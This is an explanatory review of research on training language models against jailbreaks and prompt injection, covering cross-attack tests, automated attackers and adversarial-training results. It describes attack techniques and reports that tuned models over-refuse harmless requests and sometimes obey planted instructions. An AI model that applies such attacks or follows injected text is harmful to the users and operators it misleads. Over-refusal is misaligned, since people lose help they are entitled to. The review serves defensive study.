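Developers collect jailbreaks largely to train models to refuse them. A varied collection should protect a model better than a repetitive one, because a new attack is then more likely to resemble something in the training data. Experiments on small models support this for attacks similar to those in training. There is less evidence for larger models and unfamiliar attacks. Some of the protection also comes from models refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones.

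### The cross-attack test

In a cross-attack test, researchers safety-tune a target model on one attacker's prompts and then attack it with another's. They then swap the attackers and repeat the test on a fresh copy of the target. Suppose attacker A uses role-play, encodings and translations, while attacker B uses only role-play. A model tuned on A's prompts should resist B's, but a model tuned on B's prompts should still be vulnerable to A's encodings and translations.

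The test doesn't require anyone to decide whether two prompts are of the same kind, so its result doesn't depend on an embedding model, a similarity threshold or a list of categories. Kwon and colleagues point out this advantage over their own count of clusters. The test still depends on the judge, and it can't reveal a weakness that both attackers miss. It also rewards overcaution, because a model that learned to refuse everything would get a perfect score whatever prompts it was tuned on.

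Lee and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Gemma-2b-it in 2024. They took 1,024 prompts from each of six attackers, had the model write refusals to them, and trained six copies of the model, each on one attacker's prompts and the matching refusals. They then attacked every copy with all six sets of prompts. The copy trained on prompts from their two-stage GFlowNet attacker best resisted the other attackers trained by reinforcement learning, and none of the other five copies could withstand the two-stage attacker's prompts.

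The second result is more informative, because the winning copy had little to resist. None of the curiosity-driven attacker's prompts had worked against the original model, and the REINFORCE attacker had essentially one prompt.

### Stable-GFlowNet and Active Attacks

Kwon and colleagues ran the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The figures are the shares of 1,024 prompts that succeeded, averaged over three trials.

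| Attacker | Original target | Tuned on GFlowNet | Tuned on Jailbreak-R1 | Tuned on Rainbow Teaming | Tuned on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.55% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.75% |

Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 22.5% of the time against the model tuned on GFlowNet attacks. In the reverse test, the plain GFlowNet succeeded 0.03% of the time, or on one prompt out of 3,072.

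More clusters did not always mean better protection. Jailbreak-R1's successes formed about 75 clusters and the plain GFlowNet's about 18, yet the model tuned on Jailbreak-R1 let through far more of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts than the model tuned on the plain GFlowNet did. One possible reason is that Jailbreak-R1 had only about 75 successful prompts, which the researchers copied until they had roughly 900. Another is that the two GFlowNet attackers start from the same small model and example prompts, so their attacks probably resemble each other. A cross-attack test therefore measures how similar two attackers are as well as how varied each one's attacks are.

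The Jailbreak-R1 row is less open to this objection, because another team built that attacker from a larger model and trained it against several targets. Tuning on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts cut Jailbreak-R1's success rate from 7.4% to 0.55%, while tuning on the plain GFlowNet's prompts cut it only to 3.0%. This is some evidence that variety helps against a different kind of attacker, although only about 75 of Jailbreak-R1's prompts worked before tuning.

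Yun and colleagues tested Active Attacks on four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They report the defence rate, the share of attack prompts that do not draw a harmful response. Averaged over six attackers, the rate was 99.7% after tuning on Active Attacks prompts, 91.0% after tuning on GFlowNet prompts and 39.6% before any tuning.

These averages include each method's own attacks, as well as two weak attackers whose prompts the original models already blocked about 98% of the time. The results for the other four attackers are more useful.

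| Attacker | Defence rate before tuning | Tuned on GFlowNet | Tuned on Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 7.9% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 18.5% | 83.6% | 99.3% |
| GFlowNet | 3.5% | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Active Attacks | 11.3% | 71.9% | 99.6% |

REINFORCE and PPO allow the fairest comparison because neither method generated any of the training prompts. Against their attacks, models trained on Active Attacks prompts had an average defence rate of 99.6%, compared with 88.5% for models trained on GFlowNet prompts. Much of the gap comes from a few runs. On gemma-3-4b-it, for example, the GFlowNet-tuned model evidently blocked nearly all of PPO's prompts in two runs and almost none in the third.

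Yun and colleagues emphasise a ratio of about 440, which comes from a test on the smallest target. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the GFlowNet-tuned model, while the GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the model tuned on Active Attacks. The 0.07% is probably two prompts out of 3,072, so one more or one fewer success would change the ratio greatly. Over all four targets, the rates were 28.1% and 0.24%, which is still a very large difference, with a ratio of about 120.

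Yun and colleagues also used the prompts collected against the smallest target to tune nine models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and each then blocked at least 97% of the test attacks. When tuned on GFlowNet prompts instead, the models blocked between 56% and 99.7%. But the attackers in this test had also trained against the smallest target, and none had trained against a 70-billion-parameter model.

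The attackers in these experiments wrote their prompts for the original target and couldn't adapt to the tuned one. When attackers can adapt, as in the later rounds of Active Attacks, they keep finding prompts that work. A defence rate of 99.7% therefore measures resistance to existing prompts and is little evidence that the tuned target would resist an attacker who starts again after the tuning.

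### Did the models just learn to refuse more?

All three teams checked that tuning had not damaged the model's general abilities. Kwon and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell only slightly, from 60.4% to 60.2%. The other two teams used six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and got similar results.

Kwon and colleagues take the MMLU scores as a sign that the model isn't refusing everything. But exam questions look nothing like attack prompts, so a model could keep its score while refusing any ordinary question that sounded slightly suspicious. None of these checks measures how often the model refuses such questions.

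The concern is realistic because some of the training prompts may be harmless. The successful attacks that Yun and colleagues print include a question about treating tetanus and one about the laws against assault in Spain. Pairing such questions with refusals during tuning would teach the model to refuse legitimate requests. After tuning on Active Attacks, one of the four targets, Llama-3.2-3B, blocked every prompt from every attacker in all three runs. That could mean excellent protection or very broad refusal. Testing the model on harmless requests worded like the attacks would show which.

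### Training on a sample of the wider population

The methods so far train on whatever a particular attacker finds. In distributional adversarial training (DAT), published in February 2026, Hu and colleagues instead try to sample directly from the population of ordinary-language prompts that could lead to harmful responses.

Adversarial training means training a model on deliberately worsened versions of its inputs. Let ℓ(x) be the model's loss on the worst version of prompt x that an attacker can reach by small changes. The goal is a low average loss over the population q of relevant prompts, but training can only lower the average over the n prompts it has:

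population risk = E_q[ℓ(x)]

empirical risk = (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ)

Hu and colleagues argue that earlier work focused on finding the worst version of each training prompt and neglected the difference between these two averages. As a result, a model can withstand an elaborate optimised string but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense.

To get closer to the full population of successful attacks, the researchers use Inpainting, in which a diffusion model starts with a harmful response and generates a prompt that could elicit it. They generate 1,000 prompts for each of 100 HarmBench behaviours, test them on the target model, and keep the 16 most effective per behaviour, for a total of 1,600 training prompts.

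The second part of the method handles the worst versions. For each prompt, the training procedure alters the numbers that represent its tokens inside the model so as to increase

log P(harmful response | altered prompt) − log P(refusal | altered prompt)

It then adjusts the model to reduce the same quantity. A further penalty keeps the model's answers in ordinary conversations close to what they were before.

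Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating population risk from the diffusion model's prompts. If the loss never exceeds M, and the model's prompts for a given response are within a total variation distance ε of the population's on average, the error is at most 2Mε. With ε = 0.05, that is a tenth of the maximum loss. However, nobody knows ε, and keeping only the best 16 of 1,000 samples changes the distribution the theorem assumes. The proof therefore helps explain the idea but doesn't guarantee the result in practice.

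These are the results for Llama 3 8B on 100 JailbreakBench behaviours. Each attack column shows the share of behaviours for which that attack succeeded. "Any attack" also counts plain requests sent repeatedly. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
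| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Altered prompts only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Both (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The version trained only on diffusion prompts resisted Inpainting, but Best-of-N's random alterations still succeeded against it on 88% of behaviours. Hu and colleagues explain this by distinguishing naturally worded requests for harmful content, which tend to work on many models, from prompts such as GCG's suffixes or randomly misspelt requests, which exploit the quirks of one model and rarely occur in normal text. A diffusion model trained on normal text seldom generates the second kind, so its samples don't prepare a model for them, however varied they are. Altering a prompt's internal representation does prepare the model, because it covers inputs that no ordinary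 writer would produce.

The prompts also had to be effective. Hu and colleagues compared training on the 16 best prompts per behaviour with training on the 16 worst, at the same rate of answering harmless requests. The best prompts gave 78% robustness to Inpainting and the worst gave 39%. A single good prompt per behaviour gave 46%, which is better than the 16 worst but well below the 16 best, so variety among good prompts helped too.

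DAT has a large lead over earlier defences. On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of behaviours with DAT, compared with 75% with the best earlier method. But nearly all of the lead comes from Inpainting, which also generated DAT's training prompts. The test applied the same kind of attack to a different set of behaviours. The main comparison also leaves out translated and past-tense requests, even though failures on these requests motivated the method.

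DAT also made the models refuse more harmless requests, as the last column of the table shows. After DAT, Llama 3 8B refused more than half of them, and the share Qwen2.5-14B answered fell from 74.8% to 46.4%. On Llama, the version with only altered prompts was just as overcautious, so the diffusion prompts added protection there without increasing refusals of harmless requests. Hu and colleagues can also set DAT so that the model answers nearly as many harmless requests as the original, but it is then only about as robust as models trained with earlier methods.

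### When narrow attack data backfires

Adding attacks to the training data can also leave a model more vulnerable. The clearest example is a study of prompt injection, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). An attacker trained by reinforcement learning had settled on two templates. When the researchers added its attacks to the adversarial training of Qwen3-4B, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

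These percentages match 108 and 129 successes out of the 420 attacked cases in the study's main test set. A difference of 21 cases on one model could partly be chance, so the result is better evidence that narrow data doesn't help than that it is harmful.

He and colleagues attribute such failures to defended models learning what known injections look like rather than learning to check whether a planted instruction is relevant to the user's task. An attacker can then keep the same goal and change the wording. Across the defences they tested on Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of the strongest attack rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with attacks that adapted to the defence.

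Their own defence, RETA, keeps a running dictionary of strategies from the attacker model's earlier successes and rewards the attacker for strategies that the dictionary doesn't already account for. It also trains the defended model to reason about whether each action serves the user's task. The defended model earns a reward only if it also completes that task, so it can't earn one by refusing everything. Six adaptive attacks succeeded 2.92% of the time on average against one target and 3.75% against the other, and none reached 10%. Since RETA changes the training attacks and the reasoning together, these figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from more varied attacks.

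R2D2's protection against jailbreaks is narrow, since it resists GCG but not VERA. A 2026 study by Dabas and colleagues tested the effect of variety more directly. According to Damianakis and Psounis, it found that resistance to unseen jailbreaks improved as the training set covered more attack skills, with the size of the set held fixed. Fixing the size separates the effect of variety from that of quantity more fully than the cross-attack results do.

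Training on a mixture of attacks does not guarantee resistance to new ones either. Three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign) train models on attacks produced by a combination of simple rules and optimisation. Their designers expected the resulting resistance to extend to new attacks, but the defences failed against attackers who adapted.

### How developers look for varied attacks

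The leading developers now treat repetitive attacks as a problem for training as well as testing. Most of their published work on this concerns prompt injection, because their models increasingly act on emails, web pages and files that strangers can edit.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes the company's internal attacker model. GPT-Red attacks a target, reads the response and adjusts its next attempt, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). OpenAI trained it by self-play reinforcement learning, in which an attacker and the models defending against it improve together. Like Active Attacks, this should make old attacks stop working. Damianakis and Psounis, who reviewed the developers' documents, note that GPT-Red converged on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against only one defender. OpenAI requires GPT-Red not to settle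 on a single style of attack, and judges its variety by inspection.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* credits human red-teamers with helping to find diverse issues and attacks, and presents automation as a way to generate examples at a larger scale.

Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models on a broad variety of injections. Damianakis and Psounis write that it does this because a model trained on hand-written attacks may not resist unseen ones. For Gemini 4, the company rewards its automated red-teamer for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate the model rather than new wordings.

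A Google DeepMind result shows why a general search for attacks isn't enough. With 150 attempts per scenario, an adaptive attacker failed to break Gemini 3.8 Flash in 60% of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, which disguises planted text as part of the conversation's structure, it failed in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker had missed many successful attacks that used this technique, so a training set built from its successes would probably have under-represented the technique.

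Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 warns that a model can do well against fixed sets of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic therefore gives adaptive attackers deliberately generous conditions in its coding and computer use tests. Damianakis and Psounis recount a case from the card in which narrow training backfired. Anthropic had trained early versions of the model to recognise instructions planted in tool results, such as those from a web search, and these versions became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation.

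Outsiders can't compare the coverage of the companies' attacks, because OpenAI relies on inspection and Google DeepMind has not published its list of techniques or any coverage figures. Damianakis and Psounis offer their public taxonomy as a common standard, but they have not yet trained a model on AutoPI's attacks to see how much the added coverage protects it.
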